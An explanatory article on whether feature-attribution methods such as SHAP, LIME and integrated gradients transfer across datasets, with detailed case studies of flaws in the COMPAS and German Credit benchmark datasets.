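# Whether explanation methods transfer across datasets and domains

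## What it means for an explanation method to transfer

An explanation method is a procedure for finding out what in the input, or inside the model, led a machine-learning model to its output. A bank that uses a neural network to help decide on loans may want to know which entries on the form counted against a rejected applicant. A radiologist may want to know which part of an X-ray a classifier used. Researchers have proposed many such methods and usually test a new one on a handful of benchmark datasets. Readers tend to assume the results hold for the method in general. The question of transfer is whether a result about an explanation method found on one dataset also holds on another.

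Most of these methods are post hoc, meaning they explain an already trained model that was not designed to be interpretable. They usually produce a feature attribution, which scores each input feature by its influence on one prediction.

### Four attribution methods, and models that need none

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied it to image classifiers, where it takes only one backward pass through the network to compute a number for every pixel. An image of those numbers is called a saliency map. But the gradient can miss features that affect the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. This function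 rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though x is the function's only input.

Their own method, integrated gradients, gets past the flat stretch. It needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information (a black image, say), and it accumulates the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

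In the example, with a baseline of 0, half of the path has slope 1 and half has slope 0, so x gets a score of 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the change in the output. The scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. But somebody has to choose the baseline, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, notes that this choice helps determine which features are highlighted.

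LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), explains a model's output on a single input without access to the model's internals. It makes many altered copies of the input, dropping words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and records the model's output on each. It then fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of this linear model are the explanation, and they hold only near that input. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" got 94% right on held-out data, but LIME showed that it relied on the word "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them in the atheism class. Posts from anywhere else would not follow that pattern, a problem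 the held-out accuracy did not reveal.

SHAP starts from the model's average prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, track how the expected prediction moves as the values of the features become known one at a time. Since the order can matter, a feature's score is its contribution averaged over all orders:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

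Here M is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. The formula is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a joint payoff among players. The definition of v(S) matters for transfer because the expected prediction is an average over a population, which makes the dataset part of the definition of the explanation.

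One can also avoid these problems by using an inherently interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to read directly. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recommends such models wherever a decision can do serious harm. One of her examples uses three rules to predict arrest within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three priors, and no arrest for everyone else. Another example is a table that adds points for prior arrests and for youth, subtracts one for people aged 40 or over at release, and converts the total into a risk between 11.9% and 95.3%. Rudin calls interpretability domain-specific because she does not think one kind of readability suits every field. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable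 NLP Systems*, are more cautious and argue that a claim of inherent interpretability has to be verified. They cite attention weights, the weights a text model places on each word as it combines them, which researchers first considered readable and later doubted.

### How researchers judge an explanation

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They worry about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, such as a believable account of a reoffending score that a judge mistakes for the real one. People can't check faithfulness by inspecting the explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation.

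Researchers therefore go about it indirectly, mostly with a removal test: delete the features that the explanation marks as important and see what happens to the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for text models, define the measure like this:

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ

The score is the probability the model gives its predicted class j on the full text x, minus the probability it gives j after the marked words r are removed. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is 0.6. A companion measure, sufficiency, compares the full text with the marked words alone, so a small difference is better.

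A text with words deleted, or a photograph with parts covered by grey squares, is unlike anything in the model's training data, and the model may make errors for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they overwrote a random 90% of the input in ImageNet photographs, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on the overwritten photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliarity of the pictures rather than from lost information. They propose retraining after every removal, but acknowledge that the retrained network is no longer the one being explained.

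Any removal score also needs a random baseline, which assigns importance scores at random and which a useful method must beat. A drop of 0.6 means little if deleting random words causes a drop of 0.55. Several well-known methods failed to beat this baseline on the three image datasets that Hooker and colleagues tried.

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. It matters because a model that treats two similar inputs alike probably does so for similar reasons. Low stability counts against a method, but high stability does not count in its favour, since a method that always highlighted the top left corner of the image would be perfectly stable. The choice of attribution method also affects the stability score. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) studies a related property, the drift of explanations over time, in medical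 image classifiers. With architecture and training held constant, changing the attribution method lowered the stability score for pneumonia from 0.774 to 0.606, but the score for opacity only from 0.767 to 0.725.

Different explanation methods often give different answers about the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use these tools at work, and 21 had run into such disagreements. Of the 25, 24 thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable. They looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

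### Four questions that "does it transfer?" runs together

Someone choosing an explanation method wants to know whether the winner on a published benchmark will also win on her own data. She needs the ranking of methods, meaning their order under a given measure on one dataset and model, to carry over, but it does not always do so. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) compares two variants of integrated gradients on two image datasets, FunnyBirds and ImageNet, and the stronger variant on one is the weaker on the other. The ranking also depends on the measure. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applies a new method to another image dataset, Pascal VOC, without re-tuning it. The method keeps its lead at locating the object in the picture, but older methods score higher on faithfulness.

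A different user has already chosen a model and a method, but her data change. Her classifier learned sentiment from film reviews (its in-domain data) and now has to classify restaurant reviews, which are out-of-domain because they come from a different source. She needs to know whether the explanations still reflect what the model uses. Jacovi and Goldberg expect the answer to vary. They suggest that a method might be faithful for film-review sentiment and unfaithful for some question-answering task, and they would like to see degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and regions of the input space rather than a single verdict.

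*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible behaviour on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. The paper proves that a gradient is not informative if the model is known only to be a differentiable function, and that SHAP is not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Gradients become informative when the function's slopes and curvature are limited, and SHAP does when the tree's depth is limited. So even within the same dataset, an explanation of one applicant's score supports no conclusion about the next applicant's unless one already knows that the model is fairly simple.

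A separate worry with readable models is that their inputs may change meaning in a new setting. It is clear what a points table computes, but if officials in another state record arrests differently, or police there make them for different reasons, the line "prior arrests: 1 point" no longer means the same thing. Features inside a neural network have the same weakness. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations to detect some property, may have learned to detect something that merely accompanied the property in the first dataset. In both cases, an explanation can be entirely faithful to the model and still fail to transfer.

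Finally, explanations may help people in one task and not in another. Their usefulness doesn't show that they are faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because the silly-looking explanations would make them suspicious, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

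### A worked example: one model, one instance, two datasets

An explanation can fail to transfer even when the model is simple. For the model f = 2x₁ + x₂ at the instance (1, 1), where f = 3, the gradient is (2, 1), so x₁ ranks as the more important feature. This ranking, however, is the same for every dataset because the calculation doesn't use one.

If the two features are independent, learning one feature's value shifts the expected prediction by the same amount whatever else is known. The long SHAP formula then reduces to the feature's weight times the difference between its value and the dataset mean. Lundberg and Lee state this as a corollary, and *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) gives a proof. If the means are (0, 0), the scores are 2 × (1 − 0) = 2 and 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, the same as the gradient. If the means are (0.9, 0), the scores are 2 × (1 −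 0.9) = 0.2 and 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, so the order of the features reverses even though the model and the instance haven't changed.

| Dataset | Gradient | SHAP | Top feature under SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means (0, 0), independent features | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | x₁ |
| Means (0.9, 0), independent features | (2, 1) | (0.2, 1) | x₂ |
| Means (0, 0), correlation 0.8 | (2, 1) | (1.6, 1.4) | x₁, barely |

Both answers are valid. SHAP explains the difference between this prediction and the average prediction, and on the second dataset the average x₁ is 0.9, so a value of 1 is close to average. Whether integrated gradients gives different scores on different datasets depends on its baseline. A baseline of (0, 0) gives (2, 1) on every dataset, while using the dataset mean gives the SHAP scores in the first two rows.

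The last row of the table comes from correlation alone. When features are dependent, knowing one changes the expected value of the others. Suppose both features have mean 0 and that, once either is known, the other is expected to be 0.8 times as large. Learning x₁ = 1 first raises the expected prediction from 0 to 2 + 0.8 = 2.8. Learning it after x₂ raises the prediction from 2.6 to 3, a step of 0.4. The average of 2.8 and 0.4 is 1.6, and the same calculation for x₂ gives 1.4. A widely used version of SHAP, the one Günther and colleagues study, averages over the unknown features as if the known ones gave no information about them, so it would still give (2, 1). Two programs both called SHAP can therefore give the same attributions on one dataset and different ones on another.

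A removal test does not settle which order is right, because it also needs a replacement for the deleted value. On the dataset with means (0.9, 0), replacing x₁ with zero lowers f by 2 and replacing x₂ with zero lowers it by 1, which matches the gradient's order. Replacing them with their dataset means instead lowers f by 0.2 and 1, respectively, which matches SHAP's order.

### How few datasets the tests use

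If so much can depend on the dataset, it matters which ones researchers use. The available counts come from a neighbouring field, research on algorithmic fairness, which studies whether models treat groups of people equitably. Explanation research uses some of the same datasets; Rudin's three rules, for instance, come from the COMPAS data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) reviewed 558 fairness articles from 2014 to June 2021 and documented 226 datasets, more than 100 of which appeared only once. Adult, an extract from a 1994 US population survey, was used in 118 articles, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit, a set of loan records, in 35. Fabris and colleagues doubt that these three suit general-purpose testing, partly because of contrived prediction tasks and coding mistakes.

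More recently, Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, counted the datasets used in 95 studies, found in a search last updated in September 2025. Adult appeared in 48, German Credit in 37, COMPAS in 30 and Bank Marketing in 27. These studies come from software engineering, whereas the earlier ones came largely from machine-learning conferences, so the higher shares do not prove that the pool of datasets has shrunk. Still, the same three datasets top both lists, and all three are tabular data about individual people. Nepomuceno and Petrillo warn that a fairness approach that works well in one domain may not transfer to another.

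Thorough evaluation of explanation methods is rare. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) cites a review of 381 papers on explanation, of which only 5% explicitly focused on evaluating the methods in depth. In a survey of users reported in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), 46.5% gave a method's popularity as a reason for choosing it, and only 27.9% had checked its correctness with a clear quantitative metric. Another 11.6% had not checked, but expected the explanations to be correct because they matched what they already believed.

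## Criminal justice data: the COMPAS dataset

COMPAS is the second most used dataset, after Adult, in the fairness articles that Fabris and colleagues reviewed. The name stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, a commercial questionnaire and scoring formula from Northpointe (now Equivant). Some US courts use the score to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The dataset dates from 2016, when journalists at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, collected scores and arrest records to find out how well and how fairly the formula worked. Machine-learning researchers then began using the data for a different purpose, to train their own models.

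### From county records to a benchmark

According to the COMPAS datasheet on the site Criminal Justice Datasheets, Jeff Larson, Surya Mattu, Lauren Kirchner and Julia Angwin created the dataset because nobody had recently published COMPAS scores together with records of later offences.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) describes how ProPublica's journalists assembled the data. Through public records requests, they got the scores of people screened in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, including 11,757 pretrial defendants. The screening survey has more than 130 questions, and in 69% of cases defendants took it the day they were jailed or the day after. Northpointe converts the result into a score from 1 to 10 and labels 1 to 4 Low, 5 to 7 Medium and 8 to 10 High. The journalists then searched the county clerk's website for each defendant by name and date of birth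 to get criminal records from before and after the screening, up to 1 April 2016. They got jail records from the sheriff and prison records from the state.

Each row is one person. Researchers mostly use the columns for age, sex, race, the number of prior offences, three counts of juvenile offences and the degree of the current charge, so a model trained on them uses far less information than the survey collected. The usual label, "two_year_recid", is 1 if the person had a new arrest within two years of the screening. Another column, "is_recid", marks a new arrest at any time before the records end.

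ProPublica's two-year file has 7,214 people, and a companion file for violent crime has 4,743. Many researchers use a smaller version of the two-year file. The loading code in AIF360, a fairness toolkit, copies ProPublica's filter, which drops people whose screening fell more than 30 days from their arrest, people with no score, people with an unknown outcome and people in one charge category. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) reports 6,172 people in the cleaned file.

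### The 998 extra people

Suppose the county screened two people in June 2014. One was arrested again in August 2014, and the other had no new arrest by 1 April 2016, when the records stop. That is at most 22 months of follow-up, too short to tell whether the second person went two full years without an arrest. A rule that treats both people the same way would therefore leave out everyone screened after 1 April 2014.

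ProPublica included people in the two-year file if they had either two years of follow-up or a new arrest within two years. Of the two people in the example, only the one with the August arrest qualifies. Barenstein found the pattern by plotting the number of people against screening date. Screening dates for people without a new arrest end abruptly at 1 April 2014, while those for people with one continue to the end of December.

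ProPublica started from 10,331 people. The rule for the two-year file kept 3,471 of the 3,473 who had a new arrest at some point, but only 3,743 of the 6,858 who did not. The file includes 998 people screened after the cut-off, all of whom had a new arrest. Including them raises the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% (2,253 of 6,216) to 45.1% (3,251 of 7,214).

The table gives Barenstein's counts with and without those people. ProPublica treated a Medium or High score as a prediction of a new arrest.

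| | Two-year file | Without the 998 |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, score Medium or High | 2,035 | 1,412 |
| New arrest, score Low | 1,216 | 841 |
| No new arrest, score Medium or High | 1,282 | 1,282 |
| No new arrest, score Low | 2,681 | 2,681 |
| Base rate (share with a new arrest) | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Positive predictive value (share of Medium or High scores followed by an arrest) | 61% | 52% |
| Negative predictive value (share of Low scores followed by none) | 69% | 76% |
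| False positive rate (share of people without a new arrest who scored Medium or High) | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| False negative rate (share of people with a new arrest who scored Low) | 37.4% | 37.3% |
| Accuracy | 65.4% | 65.8% |

The base rate and the two predictive values shift by 7 to 9 percentage points because all three depend on the mix of people with and without a new arrest. The false positive rate can't change, since it is calculated only from people without a new arrest and the error added none. The false negative rate could have changed, but the extra people happened to have much the same scores as the others with a new arrest (62% scored Medium or High, against 63%). Accuracy changes little because COMPAS is about equally accurate for both groups, classifying 68% of people without a new arrest and 63% of those with one correctly. If a classifier were much more accurate for one group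 than for the other, its overall accuracy would shift too.

Barenstein thinks the error's practical importance may be limited, and does not suggest that Northpointe made it in developing the score. It matters a bit more for anyone who trains a model on the file. The model learns a rate of new arrests that is too high, which raises its average prediction, the baseline for SHAP values. If the screening date is kept as a feature, the model can also learn that everyone screened after 1 April 2014 is arrested again. Trimming the file to 6,172 people does not fix this, because the filter does not select by screening date.

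### The dispute over racial bias

ProPublica's headline finding was that COMPAS erred against Black defendants and in favour of white ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that, among people with no new offence within two years, COMPAS labelled 44.9% of Black defendants high-risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it labelled 47.7% of white defendants low-risk, compared with 28.0% of Black defendants.

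Northpointe replied that a given risk label meant about the same thing for Black and white defendants. Among defendants with a Medium or High score in the two-year file, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. The company also complained that ProPublica had left out accuracy, which is similar for the two groups.

Both sets of figures are correct, and some arithmetic shows why they can coexist. If p is a group's base rate, PPV its positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR its false positive and false negative rates, then counting the people in each cell gives

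FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

In ProPublica's file, the base rate p is 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If a score met Northpointe's standard with a PPV of 60% for both groups, and also missed 37% of future arrests in both, the formula would give a false positive rate of 44% for Black defendants and 27% for white defendants. As long as the base rates differ, equalising two of these measures makes the third unequal, except with a perfect predictor, which nobody has. Which measure ought to be equal is a moral question that can't be answered from the data.

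Removing the 998 extra people helps neither side's argument. Barenstein repeated the analysis by race without them and got the same false positive rates. The predictive values fell to 55% and 49%, slightly further apart than the nearly equal values Northpointe had reported. Northpointe had used ProPublica's files for its rebuttal without noticing the error.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, criticized another part of ProPublica's analysis. Besides counting errors, ProPublica had fitted a regression to the scores and concluded that race made a difference even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin and her colleagues tried to reverse-engineer the formula. They argue that the score is not linear in age, as the regression assumed, and that with a nonlinear age term it need not depend on race once age and criminal history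 are accounted for. This criticism does not affect the gap in error rates, which was calculated without a regression. But the regression was in effect a post hoc explanation of a secret model, and its conclusion about race depended on an assumption about age. Rudin and her colleagues object mainly to the secrecy, because nobody would have had to guess at a published formula.

### Objections to each part of the data

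Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), a group of computer scientists and criminal justice researchers, object to the dataset on broader grounds in *It's COMPASlicated*. They examine the label, the race column, the features and the selection of people.

COMPAS uses a proxy label, a recorded outcome that stands in for the one of interest. Courts care about new offences, but the dataset records new arrests. The gap between the two is harmful mainly because it varies between people. Police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others, so two people who behave identically can run different risks of arrest. Researchers sometimes use violent crime instead, because arrests are supposed to track violent offences better, but Bao and colleagues cite work finding that arrest rates for these offences also vary with race. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), a law paper that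 re-analyses the COMPAS data, says that a model's designer may have to choose between predicting the recorded outcome accurately and having an outcome that is a reliable basis for the decision. Fabris and colleagues conclude that a model's true accuracy and fairness may both differ a good deal from what such data suggest.

Even if the two-year label recorded every offence accurately, it would not quite match the decision about pretrial detention. US law allows detention before trial for only a few reasons, including preventing flight and preventing violent crime. The label also counts non-violent crime and arrests made after the original case has closed, when the defendant is no longer awaiting trial. Bao and colleagues also list the unequal follow-up of people with and without a new arrest, the flaw that left the 998 in the file.

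The race listed in a criminal justice record is often the one an officer wrote down. Bao and colleagues cite a study that found these entries inconsistent for everyone except people recorded as Black. The COMPAS categories also treat Hispanic as a race rather than an ethnicity and have no category for Pacific Islanders. Researchers then recode the column in different ways. AIF360 divides people into Caucasian and not Caucasian, while *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) keeps only African-American and Caucasian defendants.

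The count of prior offences is the most suspect feature because it reflects local policing habits. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who recalls that three past arrests meant little for a Black man there, since police constantly arrested Black men over trivial things, but looked very bad for a white man. The same count therefore carries different information about different people, and its meaning may change again in another state. Someone also has to decide whether an old conviction still counts after the legislature has decriminalised the offence, and usually does so before a computer scientist sees the data.

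The last objection is that the outcome is known only for defendants whom the courts released, because people in jail can't be arrested on the street. If judges detain Black and white defendants at different rates for similar conduct, the released groups differ in ways the dataset doesn't record. A model trained on those groups may then predict poorly for the population it is meant to assess, which is everyone who comes before a judge.

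Bao and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use COMPAS as a generic real-world example for a new fairness algorithm, and that a well-designed simulation would serve better. They still support research on criminal justice data if it involves someone who knows the courts. I think the problems with the label are enough to make their case against COMPAS as evidence about justice a strong one. It is a separate question whether the same flaws undermine tests of explanation methods, which measure what a model used rather than whether it was right.

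### One name, several prediction tasks

Two papers that report results "on COMPAS" may use models that predict different things. The most common task is predicting a new arrest within two years. The script *load compas data* on GitHub uses that label with five features, and *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* uses it with seven, leaving out race and the COMPAS score. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, also uses seven features, including race.

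Others predict any new arrest, however late. This is the target in *compas-recidivism*, a Hugging Face dataset from the makers of an interpretability library, and in *compass*, a version in Grin (2022) for comparing models on tabular data. The R package documented on the page *COMPAS Dataset* allows either label. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) predicts arrest for a violent crime instead.

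Another group predicts the COMPAS score. This target is appropriate for *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025), which studies how the score treats people. *Compas*, a version on the European research data platform SoBigData, groups Medium scores with Low, whereas ProPublica grouped them with High. This changes the label for 1,914 people in the two-year file. SoBigData's version also includes the later arrest as an input feature, although it happened after the score was given and so can't have influenced it. A teaching version from UWyo Machine Learning also labels people as high or low risk, and it contains more people than ProPublica's set of pretrial defendants.

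| Version | People | What the model predicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thackshanaramana | 7,214 | New arrest within two years | 67.2% |
| *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* | 5,278 | New arrest within two years | 66–67% |
| *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, violent version | 4,020 | Arrest for a violent crime within two years | – |
| SoBigData | over 4,000 | High COMPAS score | – |
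| UWyo Machine Learning | 16,000 | High or low risk of recidivism | – |
| OpenXAI | 6,172 | "Bail" or "no bail" | 85% |

The first two rows agree closely. In the second, a decision tree of depth three reached 67.0% accuracy and a random forest 66.3%, so the kind of model makes little difference. COMPAS itself reaches 65.4% on the two-year file. An accuracy of about two in three seems to be the most anyone can get from these few columns.

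That makes the last row odd. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), which presents a library for comparing explanation methods, reports 85.3% for logistic regression and 85.0% for a neural network, using seven features. It describes the data as records of defendants released on bail in US state courts from 1990 to 2009, and the task as separating those unlikely to commit a violent crime from those likely to. It cites as its source a 2015 article on race and sentencing, which is a year older than ProPublica's files.

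The description can hardly be right. The 6,172 people in Agarwal and colleagues' data match ProPublica's cleaned file exactly, and those people passed through one Florida county in 2013 and 2014. Agarwal and colleagues do not name the column they use as the label, but two clues suggest that it isn't a new arrest within two years. Their accuracy is 18 points higher than others get, and they mark the dataset as unbalanced, meaning that one class is much larger, while the two-year label splits people 45 to 55. *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations* (2025), which predicts reoffending within two years, calls the same dataset balanced.

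The COMPAS score would fit better as the label. Only 1,403 of the 7,214 people in the two-year file scored High, so always predicting "not High" would be right for 81% of them, and 85% accuracy would be unremarkable. But a label for violent arrests would also be lopsided, and it would match the wording about violent crime. The label is therefore probably not the usual one, and it may well be the COMPAS score, but this is unproven.

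The choice of label changes what an explanation means. If the label is a new arrest, a high attribution for prior offences means that the model used them to predict whom the police would arrest. If the label is instead the COMPAS score, the model imitates Northpointe's formula, and the same attribution suggests that the formula gives weight to prior offences.

### Why researchers still use it

COMPAS is still in regular use five years after Bao and colleagues advised against using it. The data are public and free, while getting other criminal justice records can take months of applications. In 2021, *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* described COMPAS as recent compared with the other datasets. It is recent compared with a 1994 population survey, but its newest record is now more than ten years old.

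The most common defence of using COMPAS is that it allows comparison with earlier work. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the concerns of Bao and colleagues but keeps the dataset because it improves on a method whose inventors had used the same data. *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations* acknowledges the heavy criticism and gives the same reason. The argument is technically sound, provided both papers use the same version of the dataset, but it also keeps COMPAS in use indefinitely. Bao and colleagues, writing from within the field, note that reviewers may reject a paper that skips the standard benchmark, and that authors sometimes have less than a week to add an experiment, so they use whatever data is free to download.

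Explanation researchers use COMPAS because readers immediately understand what is at stake. Thackshanaramana trained several kinds of model on the 7,214-person file, apparently with the 998 still in it, and compared SHAP scores for people about whom the models agreed. When XGBoost (a model made of many decision trees) and logistic regression both rated defendants high-risk, the main factor was prior convictions for XGBoost and age for logistic regression. The paper states that COMPAS was chosen because it is well studied and easy to understand, not because it is typical.

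Other studies correct the data before using them. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) did this to keep bias in the records from swaying participants in an experiment on parole decisions. It drew equal numbers of people by sex, race and outcome, then generated synthetic defendant profiles in which the groups reoffend at the same rate. Two earlier experiments had sampled the file at random, but their samples were not available, so it is unknown how much of the original bias their participants saw. Balancing the groups removes the link between race and the recorded outcome, but that outcome is still an arrest.

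## Credit data: German Credit and the datasets used beside it

German Credit has a better label than the arrest records in COMPAS because the bank recorded whether each borrower kept up the payments, which is what a lender wants to know. Its weakness is the code table in the standard release, which gives many feature categories the wrong meaning. Anyone who wants to read an explanation in words has to use that table.

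### A thousand loans from the 1970s

The German Credit dataset holds 1,000 loans that a regional bank in southern Germany, most likely Hypo Bank, granted between 1973 and 1975. Walter Häußler used the data in the late 1970s for a doctoral thesis on automated credit decisions. The UCI Machine Learning Repository, an online archive of test data for researchers, made it public in November 1994 as *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994). Each loan has 20 attributes, including its size, length and purpose, the borrower's account balance, savings and credit history, and personal details such as age, job and housing. A loan is labelled "good" if the borrower paid every instalment on time and "bad" for anything from a late payment to default.

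Bad loans make up 30% of the German Credit file because whoever compiled it oversampled them to balance the classes. Accuracy is a poor guide here, since a model that calls every loan good is right 70% of the time. Accuracy also ignores the cost matrix included in the release, in which accepting a bad loan costs five times as much as refusing a good one. If p is the probability that a loan goes bad, accepting it costs 5p on average and refusing it costs 1 − p, so the lender should refuse whenever p exceeds 1/6. A classifier with the usual cut-off of 1/2 refuses far fewer people, so a study that explains "rejections" at that cut-off looks only at the worst risks in the file.

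### What Grömping corrected

In her 2019 report, *South German Credit: Correcting a Widely Used Data Set*, the statistician Ulrike Grömping checked the 1994 code table against another copy of the data from a Munich university and several older sources in German. The numbers in the file were largely correct, but many of their labels were wrong.

The best-known error is that the coding for foreign workers was reversed. The 1994 table lists 963 of the 1,000 borrowers as foreign workers, which would be strange for a bank in 1970s Bavaria. The true number is 37.

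Sex is a harder problem because relabeling the codes cannot fully recover it. The bank combined sex and marital status in one variable with four codes in use. According to the corrected table in Fabris and colleagues, 54.8% of borrowers are married or widowed men, 5.0% are divorced or separated men, and 9.2% are single women. The remaining 31.0% share a code that covers both single men and women who are not single. The 1994 table labels this mixed group as women only and the single women as married or widowed men. Anyone who derives sex from that table therefore counts all 310 borrowers in the mixed group as women, although some are men, and counts the 92 single women, the only borrowers certain to be women, as men.

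In several other columns the labels are in the wrong order:

- The property codes run backwards, so the 1994 table turns people with no known property into owners of real estate.
- The largest housing group, about 71% of borrowers, rented their homes. The old label makes them owners.
- The loan purposes are off by one place. The 280 loans for "radio/television" were for furniture and equipment. The 1994 table also has an entry for holidays with the remark "does not exist?", although nine people borrowed for one.
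- The instalment rate looks like a percentage of income, with 4 as the heaviest burden. It is a set of bands, and 4 is the lightest, under 20% of disposable income.

The credit history column in particular should have made people suspicious. Of the borrowers labelled in the 1994 table as having a "critical account", 17% had bad loans, compared with 62.5% of those labelled as having no earlier credits or having repaid them all. Under the corrected labels, the first group had repaid all their earlier credits at this bank, and the second had been late before.

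### A faithful score with the wrong reading

The checking account column shows how this affects an explanation. Suppose a model uses only this column and predicts, for each borrower, the share of bad loans among everyone with the same code. Its average prediction is 30%. With a single feature, the SHAP score is the prediction minus that average, given here in percentage points.

| Code | Meaning in the 1994 table | Corrected meaning | Borrowers | Bad loans | SHAP score |
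|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A11 | Overdrawn | No checking account | 274 | 49% | +19 |
| A12 | 0 to under 200 marks | Overdrawn | 269 | 39% | +9 |
| A13 | 200 marks or more | 0 to under 200 marks | 63 | 22% | −8 |
| A14 | No checking account | 200 marks or more | 394 | 12% | −18 |

The scores are perfectly faithful, since the model uses nothing else. But an analyst with the 1994 table would conclude that having no checking account lowers the predicted risk by 18 points, and might explain this by supposing that these people bank elsewhere. A rejected applicant with code A11 would hear that his account was overdrawn when he had no account. With the corrected table, the predicted risk falls as the balance rises, as any bank clerk would expect.

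A removal test can't detect the mistake, because it deletes the same column and records the same change in output whatever the codes mean. Stability tests can't detect it either. Fabris and colleagues therefore think the errors don't affect numerical results, except in explanations and exploratory analysis, and they advise against using the standard release in work on explainability. The errors do the most damage when people judge the explanations. A credit expert shown the 1994 labels would mark down a faithful method because its explanations looked like nonsense, and might prefer an unfaithful one that happened to put "no checking account" on the risky side.

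With the foreign worker column, the mistake reverses a conclusion about discrimination. Only 4 of the 37 foreign workers had bad loans, against 296 of the other 963 borrowers. A model that picks up this difference treats being a foreign worker as a point in the applicant's favour, and the 1994 table makes it look like a point against. (With 37 people the difference may be partly chance.)

Even with correct labels, the size of the SHAP scores is uncertain because the dataset oversamples bad loans. Suppose 5% of the bank's loans actually went bad. Reweighting the data to match gives a bad-loan rate of 10.7% for code A11 and 1.6% for A14, and the scores shrink from +19 and −18 to about +6 and −3. The order stays the same, but if an applicant were told that his balance changed his risk by 18 points, that number would depend on how the sample was drawn in the 1970s.

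### The old labels in 2026

Researchers have been slow to notice the correction. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* lists sex as a protected attribute of German Credit, and Fabris and colleagues found that papers at leading conferences after 2019 did the same.

*First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) studies how lending policies distribute benefits between groups and uses German Credit as one of its three real datasets. It still derives a binary gender from the joint variable, counting "male single" and "male divorced/separated" as male, and "female single" and "female divorced/separated" as female. Nobody in the 1994 file has the code for a single woman, so the female group consists of the 310 borrowers whose sex can't be recovered. The 92 identifiable women are labelled "male: married/widowed", a category that the paper's description of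 the grouping doesn't mention. The paper's mathematical results don't depend on this grouping, but its German Credit figures by gender are not a valid comparison of men and women.

Gupta and colleagues also report that their neural network reached 98% accuracy on the training loans and 72% on the test loans. The test accuracy is two points better than calling every loan good, but the standard error would be about three points on a test set of 200 loans, a fifth of the file. An explanation of such a network may be faithful, but much of what it describes is detail about individual borrowers that the network memorised from the training set.

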